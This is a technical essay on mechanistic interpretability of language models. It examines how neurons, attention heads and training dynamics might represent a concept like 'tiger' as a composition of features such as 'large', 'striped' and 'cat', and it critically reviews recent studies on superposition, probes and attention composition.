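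Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to this limit. Their abstract gives its width as √(m′ log m′), but the body of the paper gives √m′ · log m′. Only the second figure fits their statement that a small gap to the minimum remains. When each input affects few outputs, each output has a set of neurons that serves as its channel, and the network sends each input to the channels of the outputs it affects. These channels overlap. Adler and Shavit report that later work found small networks that had learned the same technique through ordinary training. Their guarantee depends heavily on sparsity. With v features active, the network's size grows by a factor of v · 2^v · log m, which is more than 20 million for 20 active features.

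The minimum is consistent with the tiny widths that suffice for computing all pairs, because the list of all pairs is always the same and doesn't need to be stored in the weights. The choice of useful pairs must then be stored in whatever weights read the layer's output, so a recipe takes up storage wherever it is in the model. Picking out one triple from a thousand features takes about 27 bits, so 100,000 concepts like "tiger" would need about 2.7 million bits. A model with billions of weights has plenty of room for that, so lack of storage is no argument against the proposal.

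### Random layers and the XOR debate

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair readable. To see why, suppose four neurons with no bias each read "large" and "striped" with weights of +1 or −1, and each neuron has a different combination of signs.

| Active features | + large, + striped | − large, − striped | + large, − striped | − large, + striped |
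|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| large only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| striped only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two columns with matching signs, subtracting the two with opposite signs and halving the result gives the AND of the two features, which is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. In a random layer, about a quarter of the neurons have each combination of signs for any pair of features. The neurons' weights also vary in size and other features add noise, but both effects average out, and the error shrinks roughly as 1/√d.

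Adding just the two columns with opposite signs gives 0, 1, 1, 0, which is the XOR. This is relevant to a puzzling finding by Marks (2024) that probes on language models could read the XOR of seemingly arbitrary pairs of features. Few of these XORs correspond to anything worth knowing. For example, the XOR of "large" and "striped" groups the lion with the tabby and separates them from the tiger and the zebra.

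If models treated such XORs as features, they would have far more features than researchers have supposed, and probes would be less trustworthy. For example, a probe for "striped" trained only on texts about large animals could learn "not XOR" instead, because the two always agree for large animals. It would make no mistakes in training but would be wrong about every small animal.

Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain the result, because layers that mix features at random make XORs readable as a by-product. This is plausible but unproven for the models Marks studied, whose weights are not random. A model might well also learn to compute some XORs because they are useful. For example, a sentence with two negations is often positive, so telling whether a sentence is negative can require checking that exactly one negation is present. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing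 any finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis about the computation. Running the same probes on an untrained network would test the alternative here, which is random mixing. One could also remove the XOR direction from a trained model and see whether its behaviour changes.

Likewise, a probe that reads "large AND striped AND cat" from a feed-forward layer may have found something the model learned, or something any wide layer would contain. Hänni and colleagues warn that even a direction that explains 80% of the variance may not be strong evidence that the model uses the concept. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on six levels, and a successful probe supports only the lower ones. The survey also cites a study in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values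 scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

Linear probes can also miss features that a model can recover. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in one dimension as opposites, so that the activation is f₁ − f₂. Two ReLU neurons can recover the features when only one is active, but the best linear probe explains only half the variance of each. When both are active, they cancel, so a model that stored "large" and "striped" this way could never detect their conjunction.

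### What neurons in language models do

If a trained model used the random subsets, each neuron would respond to thousands of unrelated pairs of features, whereas a neuron dedicated to one conjunction would respond to one kind of thing. In 2023, neurons in real models looked much more like the random case. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in one small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that researchers on another project could interpret about 1.7% of neurons even by their most generous measure.

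Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames the tools and the older architectures for those results. Roughly 90% of neuron sides have one main job and 7% have two related ones, while Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Counting weak activations adds related topics to what a neuron responds to. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The count also depends on whether the same idiom in two languages is treated as one thing. Using only strong activations, in smaller samples, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.

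On this account, much of what looks arbitrary is "recursive generalization". One neuron first learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it responded to unrelated things, but it has become a logical OR of related patterns. Almost any two topics can be linked with enough intermediate steps, so the evidence for this explanation is much stronger when researchers watch the links form during training, as Cammarata did, than when they supply them afterwards.

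Cammarata also withdraws the best-known example of superposition in a real network. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, where a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car information there for later neurons to use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that could replace it as an example. The car information may have been readable from the dog neurons without the network using it, which can result from random mixing.

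Cammarata got a more telling result by retraining InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and data. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. Among versions that differed in size by up to 300 times, the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but not neurons that mixed unrelated things. Superposition predicts that a network short of space will start to mix them. However, these results rely on one researcher's judgements of what is easily interpretable, and they concern an image network.

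In Goodfire's November 2026 technical paper, Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts on each pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, although some had several and were genuinely polysemantic.

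AI agents also wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Using a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague description of a neuron about Colorado would rule out most random text. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values back into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

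The 92.2% figure is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. In the example with 10,000 randomly connected neurons, only about 8% of the neurons fire when five features are active, even though each neuron belongs to nearly 5,000 pairs. Sparse firing can therefore occur with or without superposition. The modes are better evidence, because a randomly connected neuron would have very many of them.

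The sparsity result also varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For Goodfire's own model, the share is about 18% under Goodfire's rule when the count includes the expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. These results don't show that the neurons mix unrelated concepts, but they do show that explaining one prediction neuron by neuron would require examining a large number of neurons.

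*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the choice of texts also matters. Ordinary web text may never trigger a rare mode that gibberish or an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards would reveal.

The Anthropic Fellows study by Shone and Dunlap, also from November 2026, looks at what neurons write instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name John, but its output is simple because it makes "John" more likely in both cases. It does this with negative activations, which reverse its write direction, so a description of only its positive activations would miss this effect.

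Shone and Dunlap interpret write directions with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to estimate which words a vector at a given layer tends to promote. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

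The 1% is a share of sampled cases, and it counts only cases where a neuron writes two concepts at the same time. It excludes neurons like the John neuron, which writes one concept in a way that suits two unrelated contexts. The J-lens also has a flaw. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy positions can corrupt its average, so they developed an improved version. A more basic worry is that a neuron in the random-subset scheme contributes only about a hundredth of each of its many conjunctions. Researchers who judge a write direction by the few words it promotes most could therefore miss thousands of small components that matter only when a hundred neurons write them together. But if that were common, the strongest words should look random, and Shone and Dunlap found that they usually don't.

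Other studies have found less clear-cut results. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues trained probes limited to a few neurons to detect more than 100 features in seven models. Early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, while middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for higher-level features of the context. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most closely associated with a concept respond to others, though at different strengths. This may fit Goodfire's finding that strong activations are the clean ones. The difference in strength would help the model distinguish two concepts only if later layers respond differently to small and large amounts of the same write direction.

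A defender of superposition can accept most of this, because polysemantic neurons and superposition are different things, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Rotating two perpendicular features 45 degrees away from the neuron axes makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features are still perpendicular. Neurons that each respond to one feature can also coexist with superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this combination. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression more than the neurons do, that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

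Even if models know more facts than they have neurons, the facts needn't be stored in superposition, because several facts can use the same neuron without giving it a second meaning. The John neuron, for example, serves two facts and means the same thing in both. If each fact used five neurons from a set of 100, there would be about 75 million possible combinations, and every neuron could still have one meaning. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts depend on many neurons with related meanings fits this explanation. So does the finding in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents.

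The 2026 studies make dedicated neurons for "tiger" more likely than a scheme like the random subsets. But a dedicated neuron may not detect a conjunction. A neuron that writes tiger facts might read "large", "striped" and "cat", or it might read an arbitrary direction that the embedding assigns to the word "tiger". Either way, it would activate most strongly on texts about tigers. Researchers could tell the two apart by switching the three features on and off in the stream in all eight combinations. A true conjunction neuron should fire only when all three are on, even in a text that never mentions tigers. Goodfire's tracing of earlier neurons comes closest to this test, although Tigges and colleagues used it to sort a neuron's firings, not to look for the parts of a concept.

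## What attention matrices and links between layers contribute

A neuron can detect "large", "striped" and "cat" together only if the vector at its own position contains all three. In the phrase "large striped cat", they start at three separate positions, so attention must first copy them to the same one. Attention is also needed for a single word such as "tiger" when the computation at a later position uses one of its properties. Each attention head uses its QK matrix to select which positions to copy from and its OV matrix to determine what to copy.

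### What a head searches for

A head first gives every available position a score, then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score for looking from position i to position j is

score = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ.

Position i supplies the query and position j the key. If both vectors are sums of features, multiplying out this product gives one term for every pair of features:

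score = Σ a_f b_g (d_fᵀ W_QK d_g),

where a_f is the amount of feature f on the query side and b_g is the amount of feature g on the key side. The number in brackets depends only on the weights and the feature directions, so researchers can tabulate it without running the model on any text. The blog post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* takes this approach to a middle layer of Gemma 2, with about 16,000 SAE latents as the features. That makes some 256 million pairs for each head.

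A head for the four animals needs a much smaller table. Suppose a text lists a tiger, a lion, a tabby and a zebra, and later mentions the tiger again. Suppose also that the head's table has a 2 wherever a feature meets itself ("large" with "large", and so on) and a 0 everywhere else. Looking back from the second "tiger", the head computes:

| Animal in the list | Matching features | Score | Share of attention |
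|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | large, striped, cat | 6 | 71.1% |
| lion | large, cat | 4 | 9.6% |
| tabby | striped, cat | 4 | 9.6% |
| zebra | large, striped | 4 | 9.6% |

The shares come from the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This head's table has no entry for tigers, although anyone who watched the head would probably conclude that it looks for earlier mentions of the same animal, or for "tiger" in a book about tigers. If a "tiger" latent were added to the list of features, the single pair "tiger" with "tiger" would account for the whole score of 6, and the arithmetic would be equally correct.

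An intervention can distinguish between the two descriptions. If a researcher removes "striped" from the first tiger's vector, that tiger's score falls to 4 and each of the four animals gets a quarter of the attention. The removal would not affect a head that relied on an identity component, which only tigers have.

Softmax also makes the head more selective than a plain sum. Each matching feature multiplies a position's weight by e², or about 7.4, so an animal that lacks one property gets much less attention. Doubling the entries in the table would give the tiger 95% of the attention. Unlike a conjunction neuron, the head can't output zero when no animal has every property. Without a tiger in the list, the other three animals would each get a third of the attention.

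Elhage and colleagues found that some real heads instead attend to a special token at the start of the text when there is no match. In the example with doubled entries, a start token with a score of 10 would receive 71% of the attention if the list contained no tiger and 11% if it contained one.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke down attention scores in this way in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about visiting Aunt Sally, the model completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". The heads responsible attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" latents at "Sally", but only in these heads' QK calculations, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

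When the aunt was called Mary Sue, two pairs of features contributed independently to the attention score. "Mary" on the query side matched "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, and "name of aunt or uncle" matched the same feature on the key side. The mixed pairs contributed little. This pattern has the same form as the table for the tiger, and the intervention on "Sally" is good evidence that the model uses such matches. However, these features are not all basic, since "name of aunt or uncle" is itself a combination. Kamath and colleagues point out that their method explains attention scores, while the attention a position receives depends on how its score compares with those at other positions.

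In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for matching features without an SAE. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B lists of items from several categories, followed by a request for one category. In each model, they chose the three heads that concentrated most on the requested items. For each category, they averaged the products of the query vector and the key vectors of matching items, then subtracted the same average for the other items. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries in Llama, this left one direction per category. When they swapped two items' components within the space of these five directions, attention moved from one item to the other, such as from a fruit to an animal, though not completely.

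The method would tend to give one direction per category whether or not these heads treat "animal" as a unit. If the query for "animals" hardly varies with the items in the list, the difference between the two averages is a single query direction multiplied by a single key direction, even if the key direction is a sum of several properties.

Lee and colleagues give a related warning, based on single attention heads they trained on artificial data built from two variables, each with several independent components. Heads with enough dimensions matched every component separately, while heads with too few dimensions combined components from both variables. Neither kind of head used the researchers' two variables as its units.

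### Copying "large" and "striped" onto "cat"

Once the head has its shares, the OV matrix determines what arrives. Take "large striped cat", with (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as the vectors of the three words. Suppose that a head at "cat" gives half its attention to each adjective, and that its OV matrix doubles "large" and "striped" and drops "cat". It then adds

½ · (2, 0, 0) + ½ · (0, 2, 0) = (1, 1, 0)

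to the vector at "cat", which becomes (1, 1, 1). That is the tiger's vector from the four-animal table. A later layer that receives it can't tell whether the model put the parts together just now or learned the combination for the word "tiger" in training.

Adding an adjective to the phrase can weaken the neuron's output. In "large striped orange cat", a head that divides its attention equally among the adjectives gives each a third, so "large" and "striped" arrive with a value of only 0.67. The neuron that subtracts 2 from the total of "large", "striped" and "cat" would then output 0.33 instead of 1. A model can avoid this by using one head for sizes and another for patterns, since the heads' outputs are added together.

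The weights provide some evidence of copying. Elhage and colleagues examined a small model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. They multiplied each head's OV matrix by the embedding and output matrices to see how reading a word changes the score of every possible next word. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied: words tended to raise their own scores or those of similar words. They acknowledge that the measure isn't a complete definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is closer to copying a property like "striped" than to repeating a whole word.

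Attention heads can also change the information they move between tokens. Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of the French *petit* ("small"). They traced the step from "small" to "large" to a limited set of heads that respond to an "opposite" feature on the query side. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model predicted synonyms of *petit* instead.

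A single head can't store every kind of composition, because it chooses where to look separately from what it copies. Suppose a head looks back to "striped" from both "cat" and "horse". Its OV matrix turns "striped" into the same output each time, so it can only raise both "tiger" and "zebra" at both positions, rather than "tiger" at the cat and "zebra" at the horse. Elhage and colleagues found errors of this kind in their small models. For example, a head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. To produce the right animal at each position, the model needs a later component that combines "striped" with the animal, such as a conjunction neuron.

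### How a later layer reads an earlier one

Whether that neuron receives the information depends on the product of one component's output weights and another's input weights, the virtual weight between them. Suppose an early neuron at the position of "striped" writes (0, 1, 0), and a later neuron at "cat" reads (1, 1, 1). The head from the last example lies between them. It turns (0, 1, 0) into (0, 2, 0) and halves it through its share of attention, so the later neuron's total rises by

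½ · (1, 1, 1) · (0, 2, 0) = 1.

No single one of the three components contains this connection. If the later neuron read only "large" and "cat", the product would be zero, and the two neurons would have no direct connection even though both use the same residual stream. This calculation omits the rescaling that most transformers apply before each layer.

An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways, depending on which of the later head's inputs it changes. In K-composition, the earlier head changes the keys, which affects which tokens the later head can match. If it copies "striped" onto "cat", a later head that attends to striped things can attend to the cat. In Q-composition, the earlier head changes the queries, which affects what the later head matches against. In "the striped animal", it might copy "striped" onto "animal", so that the later head attends from "animal" to an earlier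 mention of something with stripes. In V-composition, the earlier head changes the values, which affects what information the later head copies. If one head copies "striped" onto "cat", and another copies it from "cat" to "it" in the next sentence, the two act like a single head whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices.

Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads but more than 500,000 pairs of heads in different layers.

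Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of heads compose by multiplying the earlier head's OV matrix by the relevant matrix of the later head. They divided the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices, then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In a two-layer model with only attention layers, most heads did not compose substantially with any other. The exception was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. A software bug affected the published diagram of these scores, and the researchers later added a corrected version.

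Their behavioural tests support the finding. The first-layer head copies each token's identity to the next position, so if "Potter" follows "Harry", the position of "Potter" also carries the information that the previous token was "Harry". At a later "Harry", a second-layer head uses this information to locate "Potter" and copy it. Elhage and colleagues call these second-layer heads induction heads, and found that they work even on repeated sequences of random tokens. The first-layer head's copying is also an example of matrix binding, since "Harry" as the previous token needs a different direction from "Harry" as the current one. Removing the effect of V-composition from the same model made little difference to its predictions, though Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

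Later work looks for the individual features that pass through such connections. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, developed methods to identify low-dimensional features that one component writes into a token and an attention head later reads. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, took SAE latents from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B and multiplied each latent's write direction by the query and key weights of the next layer's heads. This shows how the latent would affect attention there. They also compared latents with the embedding and output vectors of words.

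The researchers singled out latents predicted to direct more than 95% of their attention, in at least one head, to ten other latents. To test these predictions, they removed a latent from a text where it was strongly active and compared the effect with that of removing another latent of similar size at the same position. The median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large, depending on the model and layer. For latents predicted to attract attention, it was 9 to 37 times as large. This is strong evidence that one can predict some of a latent's effects on the next layer from the weights alone.

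Liu and Deng also found that many latents don't correspond to a recognisable group of words. They counted a latent as semantic if the ten words it most promoted were similar in spelling and in embedding, and if its effect was concentrated on few words. About a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models passed, but this share depends on the thresholds, which they set so that half of the latents in one chosen layer passed each test. In most layers of the Gemma models, latents that failed influenced attention more than those that passed, but in Llama's early layers the reverse was sometimes true.

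A recipe for "tiger" may therefore include parts that mainly steer attention and have no natural English name. But the test favours latents for a single word and its variants, so a latent for "things that live in forests" might fail it despite having a clear meaning. The useless interference weights that Turner and colleagues describe would also appear in these tables.

### From "tiger" to its stripes

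A model may have to assemble the word "tiger" from several tokens before it can look up anything about tigers. Elhage and colleagues note that tokenizers often have a single token for a word with a space before it, but split the same word when there is no space, for example at the start of a paragraph. "Ralph" then becomes "R" and "alph". If "Tiger" were split this way, attention could carry information from the first fragment to the last, and the early feed-forward layers could then respond to the whole word.

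The best-known account of the next steps comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked attention between chosen positions in some layers and observed when the model could no longer give the answer. They also examined which words the vector at the subject's last token promoted as it passed through the layers.

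They concluded that early feed-forward layers add many properties of the subject at the subject's position, before the model has used the question to choose among them. Information about the relation, here ownership, moves to the end of the sentence, and attention heads in later layers then fetch the matching property from the subject. On this account, a model reading "The tiger's coat is" would first add stripes, size, diet and habitat at "tiger", and a later head would fetch the stripes.

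This account leaves open whether the model composes "tiger" or looks up its properties, since the early layers could write "striped" in response to an arbitrary label. To find out, one would have to check whether the "striped" component is already in the embedding, and whether the early neurons that write it respond to "tiger" alone or to something many striped animals share.

More recent work suggests that models don't always retrieve a property to answer a question about it. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. One group of attention heads gave higher scores when the colour and the fruit matched, and another gave higher scores when they didn't. The QK matrices already contained the comparison, with "yellow" on the query side and "banana" on the key side. The researchers had expected the model to retrieve "yellow" from "banana" and compare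 it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

The researchers then weakened one "yellow" feature and strengthened one "red" feature in the query-side input to these heads. This moderate intervention changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped check sums. For 18 + 5 = 23, they matched a feature for numbers that differ by five with the "5". The researchers saw no clear sign that the model had computed 23 first.

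A model might check in the same way whether tigers are striped, using a large entry for "striped" and "tiger" in a head's QK table. This would put part of the recipe in an attention matrix, as the distribution claim predicts. But the entry could be large either because the vector for "tiger" contains a "striped" component that the head matches with "striped" in the question, or because the matrix links "striped" to an arbitrary label for tigers. As with probes, testing a held-out animal such as the okapi would help to distinguish the two.

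Getting from a description to a word is the opposite task. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2024), in *The Mechanics of Conceptual Interpretation in GPT Models*, traced how a model does this with a reverse dictionary, the task that Xu and colleagues used to test composition in context. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on English definitions and studied those for which it gave the right word. They added noise to the definition's embeddings to disrupt each answer. Then they restored the original activations one token at a time, using groups of ten layers for attention and feed-forward outputs, to see where this recovered the answer.

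The most important locations for feed-forward outputs were in two groups of layers, one early and one upper. The early layers mattered most at words closely related to the answer, such as "boundary" in the definition of "edge" as "the boundary of a surface". For attention outputs, about 99% of the top-ten locations were at the last token, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Aljaafari and colleagues infer that feed-forward layers first process individual content words, and that attention then helps to assemble the meaning at the end. Results were broadly similar for a Spanish model and for reworded definitions, although the English model got only about 42% of the reworded definitions right.

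The order is plausible, but the method partly determines it. A transformer predicts the next word from the vector at the last token, so the answer has to reach that position. Ten layers are more than a third of GPT-J's 28, so any boundary between early and late is imprecise. The study, like Xu and colleagues' test, concerns composition in context, so it doesn't show whether the entry for "tiger" contains the parts.

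### Narrow concepts before broad ones

Almeida and colleagues found that broad concepts such as "cat" tend to take effect in later layers than narrow ones such as "tiger". One might expect the reverse if models built narrow concepts by adding details to broad ones. Their dataset has 892 prompts for 241 concepts, in hierarchies of animals, foods and trees. They took the nouns from WordNet, the language model Grok-3 arranged them, and one person checked the result.

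They patched each noun at every layer, as in the example of the bagel and the cherry. They then took the five layers with the largest effects and averaged their layer numbers, using a softmax of the effects as weights, to get a "centre of gravity". If only two layers were used, with effects of 2 at layer 10 and 1 at layer 14, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27, and the centre would be at about layer 11.1. A concept's centre is the average over the nouns grouped under it. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the narrower concept had the earlier centre.

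| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 71% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 73% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50% | 63% | 69% |

Twelve of the 18 results lie in the 61 to 78% range that Almeida and colleagues report as their main finding. One of their two statistical tests supported the tendency in 16 of the 18 cases, and the other in 14. Both tests treat the comparisons as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The trees, for example, have only six broad concepts, with an average of 7.5 narrower ones each, so one unusual broad concept can change seven or eight comparisons at once. This may be why the trees produced both the highest and the lowest figure.

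The results for attention heads varied much more. The researchers patched one head at a time and counted a head if its effect was far above the median for that prompt. The share of narrower concepts whose centre came earlier ranged from 0% to about 80%, and the tendency was statistically significant in only six of the 18 cases. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that patching several heads together would better test whether concepts are spread across heads.

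Even a firm result about layers would be little evidence about most of the proposed components of "tiger", because a broader category isn't necessarily a primitive. "Animal" applies to more things than "tiger", but it may require more computation. "Striped" is one of the proposed components, yet it isn't a category above "tiger" in any of these hierarchies. The study compares foods with kinds of food and animals with kinds of animal, but doesn't test at which layer size or stripes become available.

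This evidence bears on "cat" only indirectly, because the researchers measured the effects of different nouns in different sentences, with questions about different properties. They didn't look for a "cat" component inside the vector for "tiger". The centre of gravity also depends on when attention copies information from the noun to other positions. If the colour has been copied to the last word of "The color of a cherry is" by layer 15, replacing the vector at "cherry" in layer 20 comes too late, even if that vector still contains all the model's information about cherries. A concept can therefore seem to disappear from a layer because the model has already used it.

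The result fits an account in which a model starts with a word's identity and then works out its category and properties, as in factual recall. That would be slight evidence against the idea that the model assembles "tiger" in context from "cat" and further details. But the result is also compatible with a stored composition. If the embedding of "tiger" already contains "cat" and "striped", the concept and its parts are all available at the first layer, so the model doesn't need to assemble the concept.

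### Recipes spread over several heads

Results for single heads may vary partly because heads can have several roles. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so a latent could draw on several heads. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they inspected the ten latents that depended most on that head. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The latents became more abstract in the middle layers and less abstract towards the final layers.

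In *Progress on Attention*, a set of notes Anthropic published in 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested the converse possibility, that one role can be spread across several heads. They call this attention superposition. They trained a network with 100,000 features to reproduce one attention layer of an 18-layer model, and each feature could use its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. In a second version, each feature had to use a single head. At the same error, the second version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and more of its features linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

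Some of this advantage comes from the design. A mixture can put all its weight on one head, so the version that allows mixtures should do at least as well as the single-head version if both train properly. The size of the gap and the poorer quality of the single-head features are more informative than the fact that there is a gap. Jermyn and colleagues consider the result moderate evidence for attention superposition and present all their findings as preliminary.

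They also compared an SAE trained jointly on two layers with separate SAEs for each layer. The joint SAE needed about half as many active latents for the same error, which they regard as significant evidence that attention features extend across layers. A simpler explanation is that the residual stream carries information forward, so heads in both layers can read the same features. If they read exactly the same ones, two separate SAEs would represent each feature twice and a joint SAE would represent it once, which would also halve the number of active latents. The result is good evidence that the layers share information, but weaker evidence that they split a computation between them.

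Interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku give another reason not to rely on testing heads one at a time. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3 to 10% of its heads. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, experiments like Almeida and colleagues' could miss a head that contributes to "tiger".

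It is harder to explain why these groups of heads attend where they do. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct attention patterns from pairs of features, each with one direction on the query side and one on the key side. They couldn't do so accurately with a reasonably small number of active pairs. About a thousand induction features, including one for surnames and one for words about directions, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't improve it.

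They suspected that single directions were too simple and turned to multidimensional features, though they couldn't rule out a training problem. If they are right, a head that searches for tigers may compare groups of properties at once, and its table may have no separate entry for "striped".

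## How training puts shared properties into the weights

Training tends to produce components that several concepts share. A model could instead memorise a separate list of facts for each animal, with no connection between the tiger's stripes and the zebra's, and still predict text about both. The clearest explanation for the sharing comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one weight matrix after another with no non-linear step in between. The network in the paper has two matrices. Given an input that identifies an item, such as a canary, it learns to output the item's properties, such as being able to fly.

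Two matrices in a row can't compute anything that a single one couldn't, but they learn differently. Saxe and colleagues used singular value decomposition to break the table of items and properties down into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties, and its singular value s measures how much of the table it accounts for. If the weights start out tiny and the inputs are uncorrelated, each mode grows separately, and its strength a changes at the rate

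da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ,

where τ sets the pace of learning. A mode with a larger s grows faster, because every item and property that fits the pattern pushes the weights the same way. Growth also depends on a itself, because each matrix can learn about a mode only to the extent that the other already transmits it. A mode therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly to s. The whole process takes about (τ/s) · ln(s/ε), where ε is the starting strength, so strong modes arrive well before weak ones.

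A network with a single matrix does not learn in any such order. If each animal has its own input, the network learns each pairing of animal and property separately, all at about the same speed, and ends up with the memorised list.

### The modes of the four-animal table

The four-animal table has singular values of √7 (about 2.6), 1 and 1. The strongest mode contains "large", "striped" and "cat" in equal amounts, and the tiger has 1.5 times as much of it as each other animal. If the starting weights are extremely small, the network takes about 2.6 times as long to learn each of the other two modes as it does to learn this one. With a starting strength of 0.001, the ratio is 2.3.

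A network that has learned only the common mode gives the tiger a score of 1 for all three properties, which is correct, and gives every other animal 0.67 for all three. The lion's score for stripes rises to about 0.6 before the later modes bring it back to 0. A single-matrix network never makes such temporary errors, which Saxe and colleagues call illusory correlations and compare to young children's belief that worms have bones.

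The common mode also affects how the network generalizes new facts. Suppose it learns that lions roar by adjusting only the weights from its hidden layer to a new "roars" output. If it has learned only the common mode by then, the tabby and the zebra get the same score for roaring as the lion, and the tiger gets 1.5 times as much. If it is fully trained, the tiger gets 0.65 of the lion's score, and the tabby and the zebra each get 0.15. A new fact about one animal therefore carries over to similar ones, and does so more selectively as training goes on.

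The network's hidden vector for an animal is a sum of modes, as in the additive account, but the modes aren't "large", "striped" and "cat". The tiger's vector lies entirely along the common mode, so by this measure the tiger, the standard example of a derived concept, has only one part. The vectors for the lion, the tabby and the zebra also have components along the other modes.

The other two modes both have a singular value of 1, so any rotation of the pair fits the table equally well. For example, one could describe them as "large and cat as opposed to striped" and "large as opposed to cat", or start with "striped and cat as opposed to large" instead. No rotation of the pair makes "striped" itself an axis, because a third of its squared length lies along the common mode.

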